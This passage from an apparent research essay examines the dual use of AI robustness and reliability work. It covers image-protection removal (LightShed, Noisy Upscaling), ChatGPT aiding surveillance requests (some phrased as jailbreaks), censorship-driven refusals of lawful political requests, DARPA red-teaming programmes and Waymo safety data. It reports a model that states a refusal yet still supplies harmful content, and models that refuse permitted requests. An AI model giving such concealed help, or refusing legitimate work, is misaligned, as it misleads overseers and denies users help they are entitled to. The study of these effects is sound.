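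Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, built a tool specifically to remove protections from pictures. They generated protected pictures with publicly available software and trained a model to recognise the traces the software leaves. The model estimates the alteration in a new picture and subtracts it. It detected 99.98% of pictures altered by Nightshade and flagged no unaltered ones.

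Detecting Nightshade in a picture does not necessarily hurt the artist, because a company that discards every such picture has stopped training on that artist's work, which is what many users want. LightShed can harm artists because it also removes the alteration, which lets the company use the picture after all. Detecting a face cloak is harmful in itself, since the operator of a face recognition system can discard the cloaked pictures and identify the person from any others.

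### The dispute over publishing a break

Researchers who broke these tools say they did so to benefit users. Hönig and colleagues argue that artists who trust a weak tool may publish work they would otherwise have held back, and that protection degrades the picture even when it fails. They add that their best methods use only techniques that predate the tools, so forgers may have been using them all along. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues likewise argue that weak tools may lead people to post photographs they would otherwise have kept offline, and conclude that only legislation can protect them. "We must let creatives know that they are still at risk," Hanna Foerster told the University of Cambridge. Her co-author Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi called LightShed an opportunity to develop better protections together in a TU Darmstadt press release (2025).

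The tools' makers did not object to publication. The Glaze Project thanked Hönig and colleagues for rigorous testing and advance warning. It confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on 2.0, and released version 2.1 in response. It also pointed out that Noisy Upscaling often damages faces and textured art. It mainly disagreed about whether imperfect tools are worth having. It argued that anti-virus scanners and spam filters are useful without lasting guarantees, and that artists are losing work now, understand that the struggle is ongoing, and will treat their images again when a new version comes out.

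The comparison with anti-virus software is limited because a scanner update protects the whole computer from then on, but a Glaze update can't protect a picture that a forger has already downloaded. Hönig and colleagues note that internet archives may also keep the older version. Still, temporary protection is more useful to an artist than to someone hiding their face. An illustrator whose style is hard to copy for two years may keep getting commissions during that time, but a dissident whose cloak fails after two years is then as easy to find as someone who never used one.

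Both sides agree that the tools won't last. The Glaze Project warns on its website that Glaze is "not a permanent solution", and Micah Goldblum, one of LowKey's developers, told Scientific American that future AI models could make cloaking obsolete. But the Glaze website lists adding noise among the things that do not break Glaze, whereas Hönig and colleagues found that noise alone significantly weakened it. A user who read that list could easily overestimate how well Glaze protects them.

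How much damage false confidence does depends on what users would otherwise have done. Suppose that a share k of a tool's users post their work only because they trust it, and that the tool stops a share s of forgeries. Out of 100 users, 100 × (1 − k) would have been exposed without the tool, and the equivalent of 100 × (1 − s) are exposed with it. The tool reduces forgery overall only if

s > k

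If a tool stops 20% of forgeries and 10% of its users post only because of it, exposure falls from 90 to 80. If it stops only 5%, exposure rises from 90 to 95. This calculation leaves out what people gain by posting. The share of users who post only because of the tool may be small among artists because, as an expert told Fast Company Middle East, they need an online presence to make a living. It may be larger among private people with photographs of their faces. None of these studies measured this share.

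News of a successful attack on Glaze doesn't seem to have driven artists away. In mid-2024, after the attack became public, Ars Technica's *Tool preventing AI mimicry cracked; artists wonder what’s next* reported that requests for Glaze's invitation-only web version were "skyrocketing". But large platforms had just claimed new rights to train on users' pictures, so the demand doesn't show whether artists knew about the attack and accepted the risk.

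Publication can still help forgers. Noisy Upscaling combines old techniques in a new way, which forgers could have found themselves but may not have. A forger who reads about it can apply it to every protected picture already saved. Warning the protection tools' makers first helps less than it does with ordinary software, because no patch can repair those pictures. Restricting access to the attack code may help more. LightShed shares its code only for research and by email request, while Radiya-Dixit and colleagues put theirs online for anyone. Secrecy has worked less well for the makers of Glaze, who keep its source code closed to hinder attacks. Hönig and colleagues didn't need the source code because they could run the finished program.

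A more useful response to false confidence is to tell artists how well each picture is protected. Hönig and colleagues complained that no existing tool did this, although protection varied greatly from artist to artist. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) presents a predictor that estimates each artwork's protection, recommends a method, and warns the artist before posting if no method is likely to be good enough. The paper does not establish which protections can withstand strong removal methods such as Noisy Upscaling.

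### What a defence takes from subjects

Researchers can estimate how much protection a defence takes from subjects by comparing how often a shield works before and after the defence. Retraining WebFace cut its error rate on users of the face tools from 55–77% to about the level for unprotected people. If that level stayed near 8%, those users lost between 47 and 69 percentage points of protection. If an operator already uses MagFace, the same retraining would take almost no protection from Fawkes users, because Fawkes did not work against MagFace.

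The critique of robustness research therefore applies more strongly to defences against worn disguises than to defences against photo cloaks. In tests by Wu and colleagues, for example, one pattern usually hid people until their car-vision defence cut its success rate by about 51 percentage points. CLIP, by contrast, defeated every cloak in the table once researchers had adapted it to faces, though OpenAI had not built it for face recognition or to resist cloaks. General progress of this kind can make cloaks ineffective even if nobody sets out to write a defence paper, and a conference that questions only robustness researchers would miss it.

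Researchers who want to claim that their defence takes little protection away from subjects need to test the protective tool against recognisers that operators currently use. Even then, averages can hide a loss, because a method that changes nothing for most artists may expose the few whose pictures Glaze protects well. In the study by Hönig and colleagues, however, the best-protected artists were often those whose style the generator copied badly even from unprotected work.

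## Experiments on whether more reliable language models also serve misuse

When a language model helps someone harm other people, those people are usually not in the conversation. Suppose an employer asks an assistant for software that predicts which employees will file complaints, and the assistant writes it correctly. The exchange is a success by the usual measures of reliability, because the answer is accurate and follows the instructions. Reliability papers tend to present a more dependable assistant as a gain for everyone. Researchers have tested parts of that claim on models and on the people who use them.

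### Requests for surveillance systems

Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, examined what ChatGPT offers people who want to watch others. They wrote 110 requests based on earlier research into the risks of language models and on reports of surveillance systems already in use. Half were plain instructions an ordinary user might type, and the rest used known techniques for getting past a model's refusals. They ran the final tests in May 2026 on the free public website, without logging in and with a fresh session for each request.

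One person read every response and recorded whether ChatGPT gave substantive help, mentioned law or ethics, or suggested a lawful or more private alternative. The reader also noted any response that stated a refusal but supplied something harmful anyway, such as code. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 others (73%). The subject made a large difference:

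| Subject of the request | Requests | Substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Systems combining several kinds of surveillance | 12 | 11 |
| Cameras, sensors and other infrastructure | 15 | 12 |
| Profiling or locating individuals | 17 | 12 |
| Inferring private facts, such as health | 16 | 11 |
| Monitoring software | 17 | 11 |
| Automated monitoring with little human review | 15 | 8 |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 8 |

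In response to one plain request for a product that covertly profiles employees, ChatGPT described how to estimate each person's likelihood of resigning or filing a formal complaint, then added disclaimers about data protection law.

ChatGPT sometimes refused a request but still helped with it. Asked about a government tool for suppressing protests, it declined to give instructions for identifying dissidents, then described how such a system would combine camera, phone and social media data to find organisers. Only three of the 110 first responses stated a refusal and still included code, and none of the three answered a plain request. In each, the code did a reduced or safer version of the task, which the authors still considered harmful. Automated classifiers that other researchers use for such tests rated responses of this kind as harmless or nearly so. A company that counts refusals could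 miss the problem, but three cases are too few to establish how common it is.

Hussain and Vincent developed the requests by trial and error, and they warn that the rates describe their set of requests, not the model, so the 60% figure is not a rate of misuse. Some requests also have ordinary uses. A haulage company may watch its drivers for signs of fatigue, and a city may plan a camera network openly and legally. The yes-or-no coding counts help with these the same as help with hidden microphones in a flat.

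No one built the systems, either. The coding recorded whether an answer contained operational detail but not whether the detail was correct, so a plan full of engineering mistakes could still count as help. The authors accept that much of the information is available elsewhere. They argue that ChatGPT adds something by gathering it, fitting it to the user's situation and answering follow-up questions, which would matter most to people with little technical skill. They didn't compare it with a search engine. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a review of research on how people use chatbots to find information, cites controlled experiments in which users of language models and users of web search were about equally accurate. Designing a surveillance system is a different task, but the finding is a reason to test ChatGPT's supposed advantage before relying on it.

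In at least one reported case, someone wanted this kind of help. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to China and that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights demonstrations on social media. A more reliable assistant is better at debugging.

Still, a test of one product at one time can't show that greater reliability leads to more misuse. Researchers would have to give the same requests to more and less reliable models and ask engineers to check the results. A simple calculation suggests why the difference might be large. If a job takes ten steps and the assistant gets each right 90% of the time, the whole job succeeds with a probability of

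0.9¹⁰ = 35%

If errors are independent, an assistant that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of completing ten steps without error. This applies equally to a hospital's appointment system and a police watch list. But the hospital may gain more from the improved reliability because it can't accept frequent errors, while a police agency willing to question a few dozen innocent people may have found the less reliable assistant good enough.

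### Safety scores and general capability

A more truthful model may simply be a more capable one, in which case it is probably also better at harmful tasks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to check. Their title is their word for presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. The method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
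2. Rescale each test to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test dominates because of its units.
3. Find the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most, a technique called principal component analysis. Each model's value on this sum is its capability score. The sum captured about 71% of the variation between the chat models.
4. Rank the models by capability score and again by a safety test, and measure how well the two rankings agree.

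The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. For n models without ties, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

If four models are in the same order on both lists except for two neighbours that are swapped, the squared differences in rank (d²) sum to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model. For calibration and image models, the comparison is with accuracy on a single large test instead of the capability score.

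| Property | Test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
| Calibration | Root mean square calibration error | 20.1% |
| Robustness, text | Questions chosen to fool earlier models (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| Robustness, text | Altered wording (AdvGLUE) | 65.5% |
| Robustness, text | Three sets of jailbreaks | −28.4% to −42.8% |
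| Robustness, images | Difficult natural photographs | 97.9% |
| Robustness, images | Worst-case pixel changes | −41.8% |
| Lack of hazardous knowledge | Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | −81.1% to −87.5% |

The models that did best on TruthfulQA therefore also tended to have the most knowledge of subjects relevant to weapons and cyberattacks. Improving truthfulness by training a larger model probably increases this knowledge too.

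The two calibration results differ because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. It is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. Another model is right 90% of the time but always gives 80% confidence. Its calibration is off by 10 points, but its Brier score is better, at 0.10. A paper that compares models by Brier score can therefore report better calibration when only accuracy has improved. Ren and colleagues recommend the other measure.

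More capable models were more robust to odd wording but, if anything, slightly less robust to jailbreaks. With 26 models, the weaker of the negative correlations between capability and jailbreak resistance could be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that general progress makes models more likely to keep refusing when someone tries to jailbreak them.

A correlation across models doesn't show what a particular method does, because the models also differ in size, data and training. Training one model to admit ignorance may make it more truthful without making it more capable. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can control for differences between models by holding the model constant, but note that conventions for doing so have been weak in practice. The hazardous knowledge test also measures only what a model knows, not what it will tell a user or what the user could do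 with the answer.

Later work supports the general idea but complicates the measurements. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and kept the 48 tests that gave usable rankings. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same property. Refusal tests were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so this kind of dependability makes models less useful to legitimate users.

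Desai and colleagues also found that the marking method affects the correlations. Tests marked by a language model resembled one another more than tests on the same subject did. Two scores may therefore rise together partly because they share a marking method.

The number of models also matters, as Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit of safety tests for AI agents. In one test, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Among the first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on a standard knowledge test. The correlation fell to 0.16 with 20 models. The 2024 study used 26 chat models, not many more than 20, so its moderate correlations are less trustworthy than its very high ones.

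Some parts of reliability have not improved as quickly as capability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over about two years as agents that browse the web or handle customer requests. They ran each task five times, rephrased the instructions and made some of the agents' tools fail. Accuracy rose quickly, but overall reliability improved only a little. Calibration improved noticeably, but agents still often succeeded on one run and failed on the next. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

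Researchers who make agents consistent would therefore give every user something that general progress has largely failed to supply. In their impact statement, Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could game reliability scores or use them to justify premature deployment, and that a reliable agent might pursue goals that conflict with the user's intent. They don't mention the risk that an agent will reliably help a user who intends harm.

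### What models refuse, and for whom

The methods that make a model reliably refuse to explain nerve agents also work for any other list of forbidden subjects. Researchers can see what such lists can contain by looking at which political questions models refuse to answer.

Chinese rules from 2023 require companies to keep generative AI from producing content that, for example, incites subversion or undermines national unity. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five others between 0% and 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology alone can't explain the Chinese models' higher refusal rates.

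Some answers were false instead of missing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. A developer could consider a model reliable because it always avoids a forbidden subject, even if it gives no accurate information to someone asking about Liu.

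The study has limits. Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, and most of the models date from that year. They also caution that comparing existing models can't prove that regulation caused the difference.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a more tightly controlled design in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 216 political requests, all for lawful and nonviolent activity, in sets of three. The requests in each set differed only in the place names and the word for the government. The table shows how often each group of models refused the English versions.

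| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it refused and recommended official channels.

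The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the cause supported the government (53.7% versus 23.6%). When asked to classify criticism of the government rather than help write it, three of the models correctly labelled 95.2% of it as not mobilising anyone. The Chinese models still refused 42% of requests for such criticism, so understanding the requests better would probably not have helped the people making them.

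In Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about other countries shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20. But the models evaded the question in 23% of their Chinese answers, compared with 2% in English, so counting only open refusals misses many of the unhelpful answers. The US models refused too, so a cautious answer about China does not by itself prove state censorship. Liu and colleagues can't tell whether the pattern comes from regulation, training data or safety training.

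*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compares models' refusals about political figures. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often about people born in Russia. The public version of Google's Gemini, which has safety filters, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Some of the apparent refusals were only statements that the model had no information about the person. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) describes how to tell caution from censorship by removing the politics from a request and checking whether the model still refuses.

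A state can also influence a model's answers without causing it to refuse. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked the same questions in Chinese rather than English.

In these experiments, models withheld help or information from people asking about lawful politics. The results don't show that anyone failed to organise a petition as a result, or that developers used a particular published method to produce the refusals. A citizen could use a different model, though China has blocked ChatGPT since 2023. Authors who make refusals more dependable could still mention in an impact statement that their method will enforce whatever list of prohibited requests the developer or the state supplies.

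### Whether assistants improve people's decisions

The expected benefit of reliability also needs evidence. An accurate answer helps only if someone makes a better decision because of it, and trials with users have had mixed results.

The trial closest to everyday practice took place in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya in 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes how 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients, about half of them with help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with assistance, but the data were consistent with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The assistant caused no detectable harm, and any benefit was probably modest. Few treatments failed in either group, so even a good assistant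 could have lowered the failure rate only slightly.

Gains have been clearer in specialised work. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial using heart patients' cases, in which cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the model's responses. They usually caught these, and made fewer errors overall with the model's help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studies court rulings against people who have not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with an AI assistant generally did better than reviewers alone or the assistant alone. They accepted some wrong recommendations but gained more from the correct ones. Those who could benefit include the defendants, who are not there to point out mistakes.

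Overreliance means accepting wrong advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures it in cases where a user first disagrees with the AI, as the share of wrong suggestions that the user then adopts. Under-reliance is the share of correct suggestions that the user rejects in those cases. Other studies use looser definitions, so their figures are not directly comparable.

Overreliance can be high even when the task is familiar. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), participants judged tutoring decisions with an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and people recruited online were wrong 76% of the time. People who saw no suggestion did better on the same questions. Adding a written explanation increased overreliance.

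*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives figures for both kinds of advice. On questions where the model had low confidence, participants adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. These rates make it possible to estimate when an assistant helps. Let a be the share of questions the assistant gets right and h the share the user would get right alone. Let r and w be the shares of right and wrong suggestions that the user adopts. If the user's own chance of being right doesn't depend on whether the assistant is right, assistance changes accuracy by

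a × r × (1 − h) − (1 − a) × w × h

With r = 0.77 and w = 0.61, the change in percentage points is:

| User's accuracy alone | Assistant right 70% of the time | Assistant right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +11 | +24 |
| 90% | −11 | +1 |

Greater accuracy helps both users here, even though neither gets better at spotting mistakes. This supports reliability researchers' claims about the benefit of their work. But an expert with these habits would do worse with the less accurate assistant than with no assistant. Real experts may be more sceptical, as the cardiologists apparently were.

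Better calibration could reduce w, because users would know which suggestions to doubt, but only if they respond to the stated confidence. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI expressed high certainty, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The type of explanation made no difference. Whether this response is useful or harmful depends on whether the AI's certainty is justified. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier findings that English-language models were less accurate when they expressed certainty, and argues that measuring a model's calibration is often not enough to understand the risk to users.

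How an assistant presents its help may matter as much as its accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several forms of help for people checking facts. One form raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model's verdict was right and didn't change their accuracy when the verdict was wrong. The paper suggests that the search results and evidence may have still been useful when the model drew the wrong conclusion from them.

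The clinical trials compared an assistant with no assistant, so they can't show how much a more reliable version would add. They also involved patients, who want the clinician to be right. A police analyst who uses an assistant to decide whom to investigate can put an innocent person under suspicion by trusting a wrong answer. A more accurate assistant would protect that person, but it would also help the analyst find dissidents.

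## Robustness research in use by carmakers, armies and police

Learning who adopted a method and why requires records of its use, because experiments show only what it can do. The clearest public records show open research on adversarial examples reaching the US Department of Defense. Driverless cars have produced far more data, but hardly any of it concerns adversarial robustness. There is little public evidence on police use.

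### From a stop sign to the Pentagon

GARD, the DARPA programme that later helped to pay for Nightshade, began in 2019. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a self-driving system that mistook an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit, and warns that in a real attack the car would accelerate past the sign. Later tests on production cars suggest that this is harder to bring about than it sounds. The announcement also mentions medicine, manufacturing and critical infrastructure, but gives no military example. GARD aimed to find defences against broad categories of attack, because existing ones failed against attacks their designers had not planned for.

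In December 2021, DARPA (2021) announced that GARD's researchers had released their tools to the public. The researchers came from IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago, the non-profit MITRE and the contractor Two Six Technologies. Their main product, Armory, is a virtual platform for running repeatable tests of defences against known attacks in chosen scenarios. Many of its attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a code library for attacking and defending models. ART covers altered inputs, tampered training data, copied models and leaks of private training data. The release also included a dataset for studying printed patches in the physical world and a set of defences known to be broken, for newcomers to practise on.

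IBM had already released ART as an open library before GARD "made it better", as GARD's manager Bruce Draper put it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. The military programme then made the improved version available to everyone. Draper expected the armed forces, other parts of government and private companies to use it. He wanted "all systems" to be safe, and one of his examples of an attack was tricking a system into misidentifying faces. Draper, speaking as a funder, thus treated robustness as valuable in itself, and included face recognition among the systems to be protected regardless of whom it is used to identify.

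The best evidence of military uptake dates from March 2024. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office responsible for GARD, said at a public event that some of GARD's tools and capabilities had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes the use of AI across the armed forces. He gave the example of a sticker that makes a recogniser mistake a tank for a school bus. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports his remarks and adds that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending.

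Turek named the recipient, while most papers do not name one. Military sources supported 35% of the adversarial papers at NeurIPS 2020, but an acknowledgement shows only who funded the work. Turek did not name a vehicle, weapon or intelligence system that uses GARD's work, and said only that the tools "can be customized" for defence needs. An office that receives a testing library may use it to harden a drone or to reject a supplier's product, or it may not use the library.

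### SABER and the testing of battlefield AI

According to DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a newer programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Researchers have the same problem with cars, where high success rates in the laboratory have poorly predicted what happens on the road.

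SABER's planners took their account of the threat from open research. GovernmentContracts.us' *Future Program* (2025) reproduces DARPA's notice of January 2025, and the first paper in its list of citations is *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which an altered image of a panda was classified as a gibbon. The citation proves that academic work shaped the questions behind a military programme, but not that the programme adopted any researcher's defence.

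DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a plan for a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground and air systems that the military could deploy within one to three years. The FAQ mentions two such systems, an off-road vehicle called RACER with colour cameras and lidar, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider several sensors at once, since a printed pattern that fools a camera may have no effect on a lidar. It will also receive varying amounts of information about the systems, which should show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge. Carmakers would be interested in the findings on multi-sensor attacks and inside knowledge too, if DARPA publishes them.

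DARPA designed SABER to last 24 months, and contractors started work in 2026. BidPulsar, a site that republishes US procurement notices, lists an award to Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer that also part-funded the 2020 study of primate-like vision. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes a contract for BAE Systems to develop physical, cyber and electronic warfare attacks for the assessments. HigherGov, another procurement database, records 51 bids and an end date of 31 January 2028. The software company Kitware (2026) announced its own contract in May.

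| Contractor | Value | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $4.7 million | 1 February 2026 |
| BAE Systems | $3.9 million | February 2026 |
| Kitware | $4.0 million | announced 4 May 2026 |

These three contracts total $12.6 million. DARPA appears to have published no results from SABER yet, so the program is evidence that the military wants robustness research, but not yet that this research makes machines safer or deadlier.

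### Whether a robust weapon does less harm

In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, defends the programme by saying that soldiers "deserve to know" that the AI they use is secure. Soldiers who drive behind a robotic vehicle do depend on it, and they had no say in its purchase. Testing can also restrain deployment, because an army has a reason not to field a drone that a red team easily defeats.

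There is also a humanitarian argument for making military recognition systems more robust. Turek's sticker makes a tank look like a school bus, but mistaking a school bus for a tank would be far worse. The children on the bus and any commander trying to obey the laws of war both want a weapon to recognise the bus correctly, just as a pedestrian and a car's operator both want the car to recognise the pedestrian at a crossing. The tank's crew, however, want the recogniser to fail. A more robust recogniser would protect the children but also make the tank easier to target, and whether that is good depends on the war.

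Critics can reply that an army will use a weapon more often once it trusts it. Suppose a weapon picks the wrong target in 10% of strikes and commanders use it 100 times, which gives 10 errors. A defence halves the error rate, and commanders now use the weapon 300 times:

300 × 0.05 = 15

If greater robustness halves the number of mistaken deaths per strike, total mistaken deaths will still rise if the number of strikes more than doubles. Nobody outside the military has the figures to tell whether the total will rise or fall. Bastian hopes SABER will help to transform "warfighting across the DOD", so he may expect use to grow.

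DARPA presents the red team's methods as a means of testing American systems, but a pattern that hides a lorry from an American drone might also hide one from a similar foreign drone. The attacks could then be useful as camouflage for soldiers, and perhaps for civilians who wanted to avoid being seen from the air. This possible use is an inference rather than a documented plan.

People who disagree about how robustness research is used often disagree more about armies than about robustness. It may be reasonable for someone whose country is under invasion to welcome a recogniser that a sticker can't fool, and for someone whose own government bombs its opponents to fear it. When a university team releases its code, both governments can use it.

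### What driverless cars have achieved

DARPA and many authors cite safer driving as the civilian benefit of robustness research. By 2026 there is good evidence that at least one driverless fleet, Waymo's taxis in several US cities, crashes less than human drivers do.

The most independent comparison is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. Driverless operators had to report even minor scrapes to the federal government in those years, whereas human drivers often report nothing, so the team read the incident descriptions and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). TechSpot's *Waymo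 robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years.

That study relied on Waymo only for data. Waymo filed the crash reports, as the law requires, and volunteered its mileage. Other operators do not disclose theirs, so the Institute could count 50 comparable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company.

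Waymo's own researchers cover more miles and focus on injuries. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, found the largest reduction at intersections. Waymo has since extended the comparison to June 2026. Its baseline is police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same counties, weighted towards the districts where its taxis drive most. For injury crashes, Waymo raises the baseline to allow for the 32% that people don't report.

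| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | about 50 million | crashes a person would report | 68% | about 60–76% |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | injury crashes at intersections | 96% | 87–99% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | all injury crashes | 82% | about 79–85% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | crashes with serious injury or death | 95% | about 85–99% |

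The intervals marked "about" are rough calculations that account for chance in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human rates as exact. The interval for serious injuries is wide because Waymo had about three such crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

Judgement about which crashes count as reportable matters as much as chance. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model sort the same kind of incident reports, and it classed 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for human coders. If Waymo's 64 crashes rose in that proportion, to about 79, its rate would still be 61% below the human one. Waymo's injury reduction would also remain large without the allowance for unreported human crashes, at about 74% instead of 82%.

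Results also depend on the city and on which crashes are counted. The Institute found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and a rate 4% higher than that of human drivers in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and different kinds of crash, but quoting only one is misleading.

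Injury figures make driverless taxis look safer partly because many travel empty, with no passengers to hurt. In Jang's comparison, which includes all operators, 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the Institute's study is also limited because Waymo did not use freeways at the time, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Waymo has since recalled almost 3,900 taxis for driving into freeway construction zones.

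The average human driver is also a modest standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Insurance data offer a somewhat harder test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo, that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than people driving the newest cars.

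### How much of this robustness research can claim

Adversarial robustness research accounts for no measurable share of these reductions. Stickers that confuse a neural network don't fool human drivers, so the human baseline includes practically no crashes caused by them. A defence against such stickers could stop Waymo's crash rate from rising, but not bring it below the human rate.

The pattern of crashes suggests causes other than adversarial training. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Constant monitoring of the road, safe following distances and the absence of drunk driving would produce that result with or without adversarial training. Waymo also combines cameras with radar and lidar. Neither the company nor the Institute credits adversarial defences when presenting its results.

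Research on robustness to ordinary disturbances such as rain and glare has a better claim to social benefit. The retrained Volkswagen completed all 12 of its runs, which shows that such work can keep a car on the road. But a fleet's crash rate depends on sensors, maps, planning, speed and perception together. To isolate the effect of one of them, an operator would have to run two versions of its software on the same streets and publish the crash records of both.

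An author who writes that robust perception will make driving safer can therefore cite Waymo as proof that automated driving can be safe, but not as proof that the author's own defence saves lives.

### Police, robotaxi footage and masked faces

Police have also used self-driving cars, chiefly as a source of video. Motherboard reported in May 2022 that a San Francisco police training document described driverless cars as continuous recorders of their surroundings that could provide investigative leads. According to the document, investigators had already used them several times. In 2023 Bloomberg found search warrants for footage from Waymo and Cruise. A driverless car has to film everyone around it to avoid hitting them, so pedestrians can't consent to that protection without also consenting to being filmed.

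This is a clear case of dual use, but the police needed only the recordings. A detector that resists printed patches doesn't help a detective watching a video of a hit-and-run. Robustness research would be relevant if police ran recognition software on the footage, but these reports don't establish that they did.

Recognition of masked faces fits the political critique more closely. In March 2020, Reuters reported that the Chinese company Hanwang had developed a system that, by the company's own figures, identified 95% of people wearing masks and 99.5% of people without them. Hanwang's customers included the ministry that runs China's police. Later that year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 89 algorithms written before the pandemic and found that even the best failed to match 5% to 50% of faces with digitally added masks. Some developers then cut errors sharply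 in newer versions.

Most people who wore masks in 2020 wanted to avoid a virus, not to hide, and better recognition let them open a door or unlock a phone without taking the mask off. The same improvement works on masked demonstrators, which makes this the nearest real counterpart to the second round of the imagined arms race between protesters and a state. The reports document a product and a police customer, but they do not show that anyone identified a particular demonstrator through a mask, or that the developers drew on a published adversarial defence. The obvious method would have been to train on pictures of masked faces, which requires no theory of attackers.

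### Secret use and open publication

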